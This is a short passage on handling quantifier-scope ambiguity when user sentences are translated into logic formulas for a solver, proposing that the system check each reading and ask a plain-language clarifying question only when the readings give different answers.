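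The user who wrote the sentence can say which reading they meant. A system could run the solver on every permitted reading and ask only when the answers differ. If the user wants to know whether every student read something, both formulas give the answer yes, so the system doesn't need to ask. If the user wants to know whether all the students read the same book, it does. Clark and Katz did not test such questions. Ten sentences with two readings each have 1,024 combinations, so it may be easier to ask about each ambiguous sentence as the user enters it. The question should be in ordinary words, such as "Did they all read the same book?", because a user who needs the translation probably can't choose between the two formulas.
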